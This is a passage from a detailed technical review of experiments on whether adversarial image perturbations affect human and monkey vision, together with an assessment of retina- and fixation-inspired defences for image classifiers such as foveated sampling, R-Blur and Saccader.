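Thirty-eight people took part, most of them in sessions on more than one pair of classes. Each trial began with a cross in the middle of the screen for the viewer to look at. The image then appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each. The viewer had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog".

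The short exposure left little time for feedback. It also brought accuracy on clean images below 100%, which helped because a small influence on perception is hard to detect in people who never make mistakes. Viewers had too little time to look around the image, so the layer's assumption that they were looking at the centre should usually have held.

Viewers saw images in four conditions:

- **Clean:** the photograph with its contrast reduced but no perturbation. This gives the error rate that comes from the hurry alone.
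- **Adversarial:** the photograph with a perturbation towards the other class in the pair.
- **Flipped:** the same photograph with the same perturbation turned upside down. The amount and texture of the added pattern stay the same, but it no longer lines up with the picture. If any visible pattern of this strength confused people, they would do as badly here as in the adversarial condition.
- **False:** a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation of up to 40 towards one of the two classes on offer. Both buttons are wrong, and half the images target each class. If perturbations only made images harder to see, viewers would pick the targeted class half the time.

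The researchers also removed photographs that viewers could have classified by colour or brightness alone. For instance, they dropped pet pictures with large green lawns, because nearly all of them showed dogs.

One reviewer of Elsayed and colleagues' conference paper asked whether people might have pressed the wrong button, since the buttons changed meaning between sessions. Some probably did, but random slips could hide an effect, not create one, because they would be equally common in the adversarial and flipped conditions and would push the false condition towards 50%. Another reviewer suspected the bias arose because cats and dogs look alike at a glance. That might explain a high error rate on pets, but the resemblance is the same whether or not the perturbation is flipped, and spiders don't look much like snakes.

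### How much the perturbations changed people's answers

In the false condition, viewers chose the targeted class more than half the time in all three image groups, and each result was statistically significant. The bias was largest for spiders and snakes, smaller for pets and smallest for vegetables. Elsayed and colleagues show the sizes only as bars on a chart. In personal reading notes on the paper, Tony Feng roughly estimated the bias at 1 to 5 percentage points, so viewers chose the targeted class perhaps 51 to 55% of the time.

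The effect came mainly from fast answers. The bias was significant among quick responses but not among slow ones. Groups with a larger bias also had faster responses. The paper reports a correlation of −1, but it rests on only three group averages. In the adversarial condition, where the right answer was available, people tended to respond more slowly than to clean or flipped images, although only two of the comparisons were significant. The researchers suggest this may be because the true class and the targeted class were competing.

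People also made more mistakes on adversarial images than on clean or flipped ones. The paper counts how many viewers did worse:

| Group | Viewers | Less accurate on adversarial than clean images | Less accurate on adversarial than flipped images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Hazard | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Vegetables | 32 | 21 | 23 |

The flipped column is more informative because it compares two equally cluttered sets of images. Its counts are weaker evidence than they may seem. If the direction of the perturbation made no difference, about half the viewers would do worse on adversarial images by chance, and 22 or more out of 35 would do so about 9% of the time. The figure is 8% for 16 or more out of 24 and 1% for 23 or more out of 32. Averages over all trials use more of the data and give stronger results, with p below 0.001 for pets and vegetables and p = 0.05 for the hazard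 group.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) quantified the difference in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Their first experiment has the same 38 participants, group sizes and budget, so it appears to be the same data. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher for adversarial than for flipped images (95% confidence interval). The standardised effect size was 0.66, which psychologists would usually call medium.

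They also point out a gap in the flipped control. An attack on a cat picture may hide details that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as the edges of the ears, while the flipped perturbation would leave them visible. People would then make more mistakes because they had lost evidence for "cat", even if they saw nothing dog-like. In a later version of the pet task with no time limit, people still made errors on 13.5% of adversarial images and 8.9% of flipped ones, and Veerabadran and colleagues accept that hidden detail may explain part of the original effect.

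This objection is weaker against the false condition, because obscuring parts of an aeroplane gives viewers no reason to choose "dog" over "cat". The false condition is therefore the experiment's best evidence that networks and people respond to some of the same patterns. However, it can't show how much of the drop in accuracy on real cats and dogs came from those patterns and how much from lost detail.

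Elsayed and colleagues describe what the perturbations seemed to do, but warn that human impressions of images designed to mislead humans may be unreliable. Some perturbations seemed to break up the edges of objects, while others strengthened edges or created new ones by changing the texture on one side. Many altered texture directly. The attack also seemed to exploit dark regions, perhaps because a small change in pixel value is easier to see there. Humans as well as machines could use all of these patterns, but the researchers did not test which ones influenced people.

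### Comparing people with the networks

All ten networks got every adversarial image wrong, but this 0% accuracy is partly due to selection. The researchers first discarded any photograph that any of the ten got wrong when clean, then kept an adversarial image only if it fooled all ten. For the false condition, an image had to fool only seven. The paper doesn't say how many images the researchers rejected.

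Two other networks, an ordinary ResNet and an Inception network trained partly on adversarial images, are a better comparison because they were not used to compute the attack. The table gives their percentage accuracy on pets, hazard and vegetables, in that order.

| Images | ResNet V2 50 | Inception V3 with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99, 98, 96 | 99, 99, 100 |
| Flipped | 93, 91, 85 | 95, 92, 94 |
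| Adversarial | 8.7, 9.4, 13 | 6.0, 6.9, 17 |

Turning the perturbation the right way up lowered the ResNet's accuracy on pets by 84 points, and lowered people's accuracy by between 4 and 9 points on average across the groups. Even with 63 milliseconds to look, people were far more resistant than the networks to the same images. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), the slides for a talk on the experiment, makes this point explicitly. The comparison favours people in one respect. Both test networks were closely related to some of the ten networks, which included a ResNet V2 50 with the retinal layer, and perturbations transfer more easily between related networks than from a network to a brain. An attack with access to a person's own gradients might lower their accuracy much more.

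The experiment also doesn't show whether the retinal layer caused people to make more mistakes. Testing that would have required showing people adversarial images computed with and without the layer and comparing the error rates. The researchers suspected that both the layer and the use of many networks mattered, but their evidence for the layer is an illustration based on a single image.

There is even less evidence that the layer works as a defence. The attack was computed through the layer, so it was expected to succeed there, and the selection of images makes the failure rate uninformative. The results on the flipped images are only slight evidence. The five networks trained with the layer classified 82 to 87% of the flipped pet images correctly, compared with 95 to 97% for the other five. Training with blur did not make these networks better at ignoring a strong pattern that no longer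 matched the picture, although their different training data may partly explain this.

### Why more time helped

The researchers observed that the effect mostly disappeared with longer viewing, and people with unlimited time could usually tell what the adversarial images showed. For example, the talk slides show a spider image perturbed towards "snake". Of the six people who saw it briefly, four called it a snake, but none of the 13 people in a later email survey did. However, the researchers picked this image because it worked well on hurried viewers, and one of the four people who briefly saw the clean version also called it a snake.

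The researchers offer two interpretations. The first is that people with more time really are more robust, because feedback and sideways connections have time to act while an image stays on the screen. If so, engineers might make networks more robust by adding similar connections. The second is that people with more time are still highly vulnerable, but to different images. Perturbations computed on feedforward networks would then fail to transfer to a brain making full use of its feedback, much as an attack on one network can fail on another that works differently.

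The two readings predict different results for networks with feedback. If the first is right, a network with suitable feedback should withstand a white-box attack better than a matched network without it. If the second is right, such a network may be no more robust, but perturbations computed on it should fool people who have plenty of time to look. The experiment tested neither prediction, since all its networks were feedforward.

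A simpler possibility is that longer viewing could also make the effect vanish from the error rate without any mechanism that removes the perturbation's influence. This follows from the researchers' own reason for hurrying their viewers. Suppose a viewer's evidence for the correct answer varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1, and the viewer answers correctly whenever the evidence is above zero. A hurried viewer who is right 75% of the time has average evidence of 0.67. A perturbation that lowers this by 0.2 reduces accuracy to 68%, a drop of about 7 points. An unhurried viewer who is right 99.5% of the time has average evidence of 2.58. Lowering this by the same 0.2 reduces accuracy to 99.1%, a drop of about 0.4 points that almost nobody would notice.

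Eye movements could also explain why unhurried viewers did better. They can look straight at the ear or the snout, whereas the retinal layer was designed for a gaze fixed on the centre of the image. The people who answered the email survey could also sit at any distance from their screens. Because exposure time, gaze and viewing conditions changed together, their better performance is weak evidence for feedback in particular. One of the conference reviewers asked how performance would change with longer or shorter exposures. Testing a range of exposure times with the gaze held still would have helped to separate these explanations.

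The researchers speculated that similar methods might one day make a politician's face look more or less trustworthy, or help radiologists stay attentive. The effect they measured was far more limited, a shift of a few percentage points in hurried choices between two options.

The first version of the paper opens with a photograph of a cat that, after perturbation, looks like a dog however long one studies it. By convention, the original image determines the correct label, so everyone who sees a dog is wrong. But one could equally say that the perturbation turned the picture into one of a dog. Elsayed and colleagues raise this problem and suggest repeating the work on tasks with objectively correct answers, such as mathematical questions, where if people and machines gave the same wrong answer, there would be no dispute that it was wrong.

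## Further tests of adversarial images on people and monkeys

In the 2018 experiment, perturbations computed on neural networks shifted the answers people gave under time pressure by a few percentage points. Later experimenters removed the time limit, tried other kinds of adversarial image, and computed perturbations on networks that were hard to fool. One group used adversarial images to target neurons it recorded in a monkey's brain. The effects on people range from a bias of 2 percentage points to changed answers on about 90% of trials. Much of this variation comes from differences in the size of the perturbation, the network used to compute it, and the question people were asked.

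### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people can tell how a machine classified an image that fooled it. They took five existing sets of adversarial images, none designed with human vision in mind, and recruited 1,800 people online. Half of their eight experiments used 48 "fooling images", abstract patterns that an evolutionary algorithm had altered until AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, classified them with high confidence as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. In all but one experiment, participants knew that a machine had labeled each picture and tried to guess the label. The pictures stayed on the screen until they chose.

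Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the percentage of people who matched the machine more often than chance, which ranged from 81% to 98%. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often the average person matched the machine.

| Images and choice of answers | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
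|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns: 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling patterns: 48 labels, asked "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static: eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits: nine labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
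| Photographs with noise in one corner: two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an adversarial texture: two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

With 48 labels, anyone who matched the machine on two of the 48 images counted as above chance, as did half of those who matched it once. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would count as above chance by this standard. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the machine on half the images. The original count is a fair way to show that people and machines share some information about these patterns, but it is a poor measure of how much they share.

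Much of the agreement came from a few images. One that the network called a chain-link fence looked like a chain-link fence, while agreement on 21 of the 48 patterns was at or below chance. For the rest, people seemed to rule out unlikely labels using colour or rough shape. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the patterns and four labels for each. For a fluorescent orange curve that the network called a volcano, the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement averaged 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random.

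In another experiment they kept the labels but swapped the patterns for others that the network classified just as confidently. People agreed with the network well above chance on the patterns that looked most like their labels and below chance on those that looked least like them. They also made their own static-like images by running a gradient attack from random pixels. People matched these to the network's labels no better than chance, and no single image did significantly better.

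People can guess the machine's answer more easily when the alternatives are random labels than when they are chosen for their resemblance to the image. But the network chose "volcano" with over 99% confidence, even though its options included those same resembling labels and hundreds of others. People either couldn't see what the network was using to make that choice or didn't associate it with a volcano.

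Zhou and Firestone conjectured that people will see a resemblance to the target class whenever the noise is visible, the attack transfers to other systems, and the attacked system recognises objects about as well as people do. Dujmović and colleagues tested patterns that at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People picked that label more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but less often than chance when they were plausible. These results support only a weak form of the conjecture, though the researchers had removed any patterns that plainly showed the labelled object, which lowers agreement between people and networks.

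These experiments tested what people can make of an image, and hardly anyone in them was fooled. Zhou and Firestone compare the fooling patterns to a cloud that looks like a dog without appearing to be one. A person can make that distinction, but a classifier has to pick a label. They also doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the perturbed panda, and suggest that the limits of human eyesight may explain this better than any difference in how people and networks recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that some attacks visibly change an object's colour or pose and still fool only the network.

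### Choosing between two versions of a picture

A perturbation might influence people without changing their answer, because what the photograph shows is much more obvious than the perturbation. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side, with different perturbations, and asked which looked more like a target such as a cat or a bottle. The obvious content was the same in both, so it gave no reason to choose either. Both versions stayed on the screen until the person chose. The perturbations changed pixel values by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 on the 0–255 scale, compared with 32 in the 2018 study. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments.

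The researchers computed the perturbations on six networks together. Participants were at home, at unknown distances from unknown screens, so the perturbations had to work under varied viewing conditions. To find ones that did, the researchers rotated, resized and shifted the picture at random at each step of the attack. They again put a retinal layer in front of the networks. The 2018 experiment had not settled whether this layer increased the bias, and the researchers could not detect a reliably strong increase from adding it.

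| Pair of images | Question | Bias towards the networks' answer (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A cat perturbed to be more cat-like, and the same cat perturbed to be less so | Which is more cat-like? | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation flipped left to right | Which is more cat-like? | 5 to 7 points |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? Or which is more truck-like? | 5 to 7 points |

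A bias of 5 points means that people chose the version the networks favoured 55% of the time. The first comparison has a weakness, since a perturbation could make a cat more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. In the second, the unflipped perturbation distorted the picture more, although a separate check indicated that people weren't choosing by distortion. The third avoids both problems because the same pair of pictures produced different choices depending on the question, so people must have been responding to something specific to cats or trucks.

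The effect appeared even at a budget of 2, but it was tiny. In the third experiment, where chance was 50%, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, while a network that had not been used to compute the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. When people classified single images, they made relatively few mistakes even at a budget of 16. The experiment therefore shows that people are sensitive to some of the same patterns as networks, but it did not produce adversarial examples for people in the usual sense, because the choice between pictures had no correct answer.

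Veerabadran and colleagues also compared perturbations from convolutional networks with perturbations from vision transformers, whose structure is less like the visual cortex because any part of the image can interact directly with any other. When people chose between the two at a budget of 16, they judged the transformers' images to be more like the target class, by a margin of 10 to 13 points. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people's preferences were weakly correlated with the difference in edge strength. When the researchers tested each kind separately, the biases were 2.5 and 1.5 points, and the difference was not significant. In both tests, a closer match to the brain's wiring didn't make a network better at finding patterns that influence people. The researchers think that networks and people have both learned subtle regularities of natural images, which fits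 Ilyas and colleagues' account of useful but fragile features.

### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

A network that resists small perturbations has to rely on patterns that survive them, and people may use some of those patterns too. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, computed perturbations using an ordinary ResNet-50 and three copies adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. They showed the images to 119 people recruited online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds with no mask after it, and the viewer then had unlimited time to choose one of nine animal categories. They corrected for random button presses by measuring how often each person failed to tell a circle from a triangle.

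Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect. With perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal when the image was changed with an L2 budget of 30. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target animal with the same budget had no measurable effect. In follow-up experiments, showing the image for 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so this effect doesn't depend on brief viewing, whereas the 2018 effect mostly did.

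The budget is large, though. L2 budgets are hard to compare with the per-pixel budgets used elsewhere, so the table shows both on one scale for a 224 × 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1. The per-pixel rows assume that every value changes by the full amount.

| Change to the image | L2 size |
|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1.7 |
| Every value by 4/255, RobustBench's ImageNet budget | 6.1 |
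| Every value by 16/255 | 24.3 |
| Largest budget in the main results of Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo | 30 |
| Every value by 32/255, the 2018 budget | 48.7 |
| Replacing one typical ImageNet photograph with another | about 130 |

Gaziv and colleagues chose a budget of 30 because people's answers are stable under random noise up to about that size. But an attacker can choose changes that affect people's answers more than random noise of the same size. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, note that above an L2 budget of 20 it is trivial to change people's answers by pasting in part of another object. If two typical photographs are 130 apart and the difference is spread evenly across the image, a budget of 30 is enough to replace about 5% of it, a square of 52 × 52 pixels.

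It is unclear whether the perturbation fooled people or turned the image into a picture of a different animal. Keeping the original label would make 90% of the answers here wrong, but the cat that became a dog in the 2018 paper raised the same doubt about whether to keep it. The problem can also affect standard benchmarks with small images. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) had people check attacked CIFAR-10 images and found that some no longer showed their original class. A network that "fails" on such an image may be giving the answer a person would give, so 100% robust accuracy is not a sensible goal on that test.

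The experiment indirectly supports the claim that human and machine vision differ. Adversarial training changed which patterns the network used, and attacks on it then began to affect people. This does not justify concluding that robust networks see as people do, since Reznik and colleagues found that such networks predict people's choices poorly on images designed to make the networks disagree.

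Veerabadran and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Yuan and colleagues fitted a network to recordings from face-selective neurons in macaques and used it to push images towards another category. Both monkeys and people changed their choices as predicted. According to Guo and colleagues, the perturbations were clearly visible, with L2 sizes of 21.4 to 43.

### An attack on recorded neurons

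Guo and colleagues tested much smaller perturbations and measured neurons directly instead of asking the subject for a decision. They recorded from IT, the last stage of the ventral stream, using two grids of electrodes implanted in a macaque. Each of the 21 recording sites picked up signals from several neighbouring neurons. The gradients of those neurons are unknown, so they built a network to stand in for them and improved it over six days.

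1. They took a ResNet-50 that had been adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 2 and connected one of its late layers to 21 outputs, one per site. At first the connections were random.
2. For each site they ran PGD on the stand-in, once to raise the predicted firing rate and once to lower it, and kept whichever image promised the larger change.
3. The monkey looked at a fixed point while clean and attacked images appeared in shuffled order, each for 100 milliseconds. A clean image and its attacked version were on average 25 minutes apart, so the site was unlikely to have grown used to the picture. The researchers counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after each image appeared.
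4. They retrained the whole stand-in on these responses, including the responses to attacked images.
5. The next day they computed new attacks on new photographs with the improved network and repeated the recording.

Retraining made the perturbations more effective. For those with an L2 size of 1, the measured change in firing was 2.7 times as large on the sixth day as on the second. Random noise and blending towards another photograph changed firing much less, which helps explain why earlier recordings had not shown this sensitivity.

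To compare neurons with network units, Guo and colleagues defined the sensitivity of site i to an image x as the largest change that any allowed perturbation produces in its response r:

s_i(x, ε) = max |r_i(x) − r_i(x + δ)|, subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

They averaged this over images and divided by σ_i, the standard deviation of the site's responses to many clean photographs. If that standard deviation is 40 spikes per second and the attack changes the site's response by 60 on average, its sensitivity is 1.5. The division removes the units, so the same measure works for an artificial neuron.

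Neural noise could have inflated the result, because it keeps the average absolute difference between two responses above zero even if the perturbation does nothing. The researchers therefore counted a change as positive if it went in the direction the previous day's stand-in had predicted, and as negative otherwise. Random changes then cancel out, and wrong predictions make the estimate too low.

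In an ordinary ResNet-50, attacks moved the units of the last layer before the classifier by more than ten times their normal variation. The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive, but the units of two networks adversarially trained with a budget of 3 were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The comparison also favoured the IT sites, because the researchers used the artificial units' own gradients to attack them and kept the best of 100 runs, but used only transferred attacks on the IT sites.

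Neuroscientists often describe IT neurons by the categories they respond to most, but the perturbations could also override these preferences. Guo and colleagues took photographs from each site's least preferred category, such as dogs, and perturbed them to raise its firing. Most sites needed an L2 budget of only a few units to respond as strongly as they did to their preferred category. (The paper gives the average as 4.0 in one place and slightly over 2.5 in another.) At a budget of 10, the firing rate averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred photographs, and the images usually still didn't look like the preferred category.

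Guo and colleagues use this result to question the belief that copying the brain's representations would make networks robust. If the units of an adversarially trained network are already less sensitive than IT neurons, an exact copy of IT would have no advantage over that network, at least unit by unit. Copying IT could still improve on an ordinary network, since IT was far less sensitive than the ordinary ResNet-50. The result also comes from 21 sites in one animal and concerns individual units, while a classifier's decision depends on many units together.

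### Sensitive neurons and stable perception

The smallest perturbations that changed the responses of the monkey's neurons were practically invisible to people. Guo and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of images in quick succession and asked whether the two were identical. For perturbations with an L2 size of 1, participants were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The neurons and the judgements came from different species, but it is still unclear how perception can be so steady if the neurons it depends on are not.

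Guo and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Recognition may seem more robust than it is because nobody has attacked it well enough. Or the brain may correct the errors, either across the whole population of IT neurons or in a later area that receives their signals. The 2023 experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo gives some support to the first explanation, since people's answers were much easier to change than earlier tests had suggested. But its largest effects needed budgets of about 30, while the neurons' responses had already changed at budgets of 1 to 10.

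Pooling the responses of many neurons is a form of error correction that works against only some attacks. Suppose a later area adds up the responses of 100 neurons that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker has a large enough L2 budget to move any one of them by 1. The total has a standard deviation of 10, so an attack on a single neuron moves it by only a tenth of its normal variation. If the neurons respond to unrelated patterns of pixels, however, the attacker can divide the same budget among all 100 and move each by 0.1. The total then moves by 10, or one standard deviation, which is the same relative change that the attacker can cause in a single neuron by targeting it alone.

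Robust perception would therefore need a more selective readout that relies on combinations of neurons whose activity small image changes can barely affect. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, provide the most relevant measurements. They recorded from about ten IT sites at a time in six experiments on three macaques. On the first day, they fitted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to the sites' responses to about 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they used the model to compute image perturbations that would push the sites' combined activity in a chosen direction. On the second day, they showed the monkeys the perturbed images.

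A direction specifies how the sites should change relative to one another, such as raising sites 2 and 5 equally and leaving the others unchanged. If Δ is the vector of changes in all the sites and û is the chosen direction, the intended effect is Δ·û and the rest of Δ is a side effect. The attack increased the intended effect and penalised the side effect once it passed a set limit. The typical intended effect was 2.7 standard deviations of a site's normal range, about 2.6 times the size of the side effects. When the changes were averaged over many images, the ratio rose to 4.9 because the side effects varied from image to image and partly cancelled.

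The effects were larger when the target was a single site. One site that fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second for the unaltered photographs averaged 514 for the perturbed ones. The researchers also reproduced the MIT logo as a pattern of activity, using eleven directions across six sites. They did this with short sequences of image crops that imitated a moving gaze, at about 180 milliseconds per crop. The effects were about as strong as with isolated pictures.

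Some directions were much easier to push than others. The network predicted effects ranging from roughly 4 to 10 standard deviations. The monkeys' neurons generally followed the same ranking, although the effects were smaller than predicted. A brain that relied mainly on the directions that were harder to push would be more stable than its individual neurons, but the study didn't test whether the brain does this, and activity still shifted along those directions. The study also sampled only about ten sites at a time from an area with some 10 million neurons.

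The perturbed images looked nearly unchanged to the researchers, so they suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same percept. That would explain how perception can stay steady when the neurons are so sensitive. This is still a guess, because the monkeys only had to look at a dot, and neither they nor any people had to report what the images showed. The procedure also set no explicit limit on how much the pixels could change, so the results can't be compared directly with those of Guo and colleagues.

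### Attacks without the brain's gradients

All of these experiments attacked a brain through a substitute network, so a weak effect may only mean that the substitute was poor. Guo and colleagues nearly tripled their effect in a few days by improving their substitute. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo compared two networks, using the same photographs and the same limits on how much the images could be changed. Images made with an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people's answers, while those made with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 changed the answers on most trials. If they had tested only the ordinary network, their participants would have seemed almost immune.

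The measured effects are therefore lower bounds on how vulnerable people are to perturbations of a given size. A white-box attack on a person would require the gradients of the whole path from the eye to the answer, so even a perfect model of the 21 recorded sites would not make one possible.

For the same reason, comparing people's accuracy with a network's robust accuracy under white-box attack is unfair. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo instead compared people with a second network of the same design, trained separately from the one used to generate the perturbations. The perturbations had to be about twice as large for people to make as many errors as the second network. But the second network was much more similar to the first than a human brain is, so part of this difference probably arose because the attack transferred better to the network than to people.

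## Retinal processing, foveal blur and eye movements as defences

The eye is the easiest part of the visual system to imitate, because an engineer can put a model of it in front of an ordinary classifier without changing the classifier. Most defences of this kind imitate the loss of resolution away from the centre of gaze, the eye's continual movement, or both. The 2018 retinal layer also reproduced the loss of resolution, but it was meant to help attacks work on people, whereas the designers of the defences hoped the same blur would protect classifiers.

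### What blur and extra views could do

Blur removes fine patterns, which make up much of a typical perturbation. Suppose a defence shrinks a 32 × 32 image to 4 × 4 by averaging blocks of 64 pixels. If an attacker changes each pixel by 8, haphazardly up or down, the changes mostly cancel, and the average typically moves by 8/√64, or 1. But an attacker who knows about the shrinking can change all 64 pixels in the same direction, which moves the average by the full 8.

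Under the maximum norm, blur limits the patterns an attacker can use but doesn't weaken the largest change they can make. A colour image shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels has only 48 numbers, so for a roughly linear network with gradients of equal size, well-chosen signs would be about 7 times (√48) as effective as random ones, down from about 55 times at full size. That would be a real gain in robustness, but few objects are recognisable at 4 × 4. A fovea is a compromise that keeps fine detail in one place, and an attacker can put a fine perturbation there.

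Using several fixation points might help in a different way. Suppose a network averages its scores over five views, and the correct class leads by 3 points. A perturbation that raises a wrong class by 5 points in one view and has no effect in the others raises its average by only 1, so it fails. An attacker who knows about all five views will follow the gradient of the average score, and needs to gain an average of just over 3 points per view. Whether one perturbation can do this within the size limit depends on how differently the network responds to the five views.

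Training on blurred or warped images may also help indirectly, by leading the network to rely on larger shapes, which small perturbations affect less. That benefit would remain even if an attacker accounted for the blur when computing the perturbation, because it would lie in the network's weights.

### Several fixation points

In 2015, Luo and colleagues proposed that foveation makes networks naturally resistant to adversarial examples. Elsayed, Kornblith and Le (2019), in *Saccader*, point out that Luo and colleagues tested only whether an adversarial image designed for one crop of a picture also worked on other crops. This tests whether an attack transfers from the view it targets to the one the defender uses, so it provides little evidence about attackers who target every view. Other researchers had by then made adversarial images that still worked after rescaling, rotation and shifting.

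Vuyyuru, Banburski and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, ran the harder test on two designs. Their "retinal fixations" model samples the image less densely with distance from a fixation point, then passes the warped image to an ordinary ResNet. Their "cortical fixations" model imitates the range of receptive-field sizes in V1. It crops four squares around the fixation point, from 40 to 240 pixels wide, resizes them all to 40 × 40 pixels, and gives each to its own small network before combining the results.

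Both models average their scores over five fixed fixation points. The evaluation is unusually clean because nothing is random and the researchers had PGD follow the exact gradient through the sampling. They compared the models with an ordinary ResNet and with the same network applied to several plain crops. For perturbation budgets up to 0.02 on a 0–1 scale, about 5/255, both models were roughly 0 to 30 percentage points more accurate than the better baseline, depending on the dataset and the attack. Most of this benefit disappeared at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, both models did consistently worse than an adversarially trained network, and their accuracy fell to about 0% at a budget of 0.05, or 13/255.

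The researchers then removed parts of each design to see which ones mattered:

- **Plain crops**, with no uneven sampling, were consistently less robust than the retinal model, so looking at several regions was not enough.
- **Even resampling**, which shrinks each crop uniformly and enlarges it again, was worse than the best baseline. The unevenness of the retinal sampling therefore seems to matter.
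- **Splitting the network into branches** without giving them different scales had no effect or made robustness worse.
- **Blurring the crops** helped a little, and using only the widest, most heavily shrunk crop helped more. The full cortical model did better still, which suggests that combining scales adds something.

Vuyyuru and colleagues suspect that uneven sampling pushes the network towards larger-scale features during training. They did not test this, although Ilyas and colleagues' methods for separating robust from fragile features would have been suitable.

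The checks found no sign of gradient masking. PGD was at least as strong as a one-step attack, and extending it to as many as 1,000 steps lowered accuracy only slightly further. White-box attacks beat attacks transferred from an ordinary ResNet, and accuracy fell to zero when the perturbation budget became very large. The retinal model also lost no clean accuracy, scoring 62.9% on ImageNet against 61.3% for plain crops and 59.5% for the ordinary network, while the cortical model dropped to 56.3%. These results are fairly good evidence that uneven sampling adds a little real robustness, though far less than adversarial training does.

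Even this small amount of robustness may depend on an easy task. Most of the experiments used ten ImageNet classes, such as pandas and snakes, which the researchers chose to look different from one another. *SAFER-AiD* (Liu, Ts'o and colleagues, 2025) lists the retinal model's accuracy on full ImageNet as 0.0% under 25 steps of Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, at a budget of only 1/255. Full ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, so there is nearly always a wrong class that the model could easily confuse with the correct one.

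The same comparison includes R-Blur, which Shah, Kashaf and Raj introduced in 2023. It blurs the image and reduces its colour to imitate the retina. With a ResNet-18 classifier, R-Blur kept 18.0% accuracy under perturbations of 1/255, 2.7% at 2/255 and 0% at 4/255. An undefended ResNet-18 scored 0% at all three sizes, so R-Blur gives some protection, but a slightly larger perturbation overcomes it.

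### A network that chooses where to look

People look at whatever seems informative rather than at five fixed points, and Elsayed, Kornblith and Le built Saccader to do something similar. One part of the network computes features for 361 overlapping patches, each 77 pixels wide, of a 224 × 224 image. Another part picks a sequence of patches, and the network averages its class scores over the first six. They wanted to make the network's decisions easier to interpret, since a patch that the classifier never uses can't have contributed to its score. They were not promoting a defence, and they reported their robustness test in an appendix.

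The choice of a patch is a jump from one location to another, so it has no useful gradient. A defender might hope that this alone would stop PGD. But once Saccader has chosen its patches, the classifying part still has a gradient with respect to the pixels inside them, and the researchers attacked through that. They also ran an attack called SPSA, which needs no gradients at all. SPSA picks a random pattern v of +1s and −1s, adds a small multiple c of it to the image, subtracts the same multiple, and compares the two losses:

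estimated gradient = v · [L(x + cv) − L(x − cv)] / 2c

One such estimate is very noisy, so the attack averages many. In this test it tried up to 819,200 inputs per image, which took so much computation that the researchers used only 3,906 ImageNet photographs. The table gives accuracy under perturbations of up to 2/255. It includes an older glimpse-based model called DRAM and a BagNet, which is the patch classifier inside Saccader without the mechanism for choosing patches.

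| Network | Clean | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saccader | 70.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| DRAM | 66.6% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| BagNet | 72.0% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Every network's accuracy fell below 1% under at least one of the two attacks. The BagNet row shows why it is worth running both. BagNet kept 5.5% accuracy under PGD but almost none under the other attack, which didn't depend on BagNet's gradients.

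Saccader always looks at the same places in a given image. Elsayed, Kornblith and Le say that random glimpses might add some robustness, but they expect attackers to adapt by optimising over many crops. They add that a non-differentiable choice of where to look may hinder adversarial training, which needs gradients to generate its attacks.

### Many resolutions and many layers at once

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), at Google DeepMind, proposed the most ambitious defence in this family in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. In their perceptual explanation of adversarial examples, people classify what they see using an implicit function, which a network learns almost correctly from labelled pictures. An attacker finds the inputs where the network's version is wrong. They think part of the problem is that people classify a stream of shifting, differently blurred images, while a network gets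 one sharp image per label.

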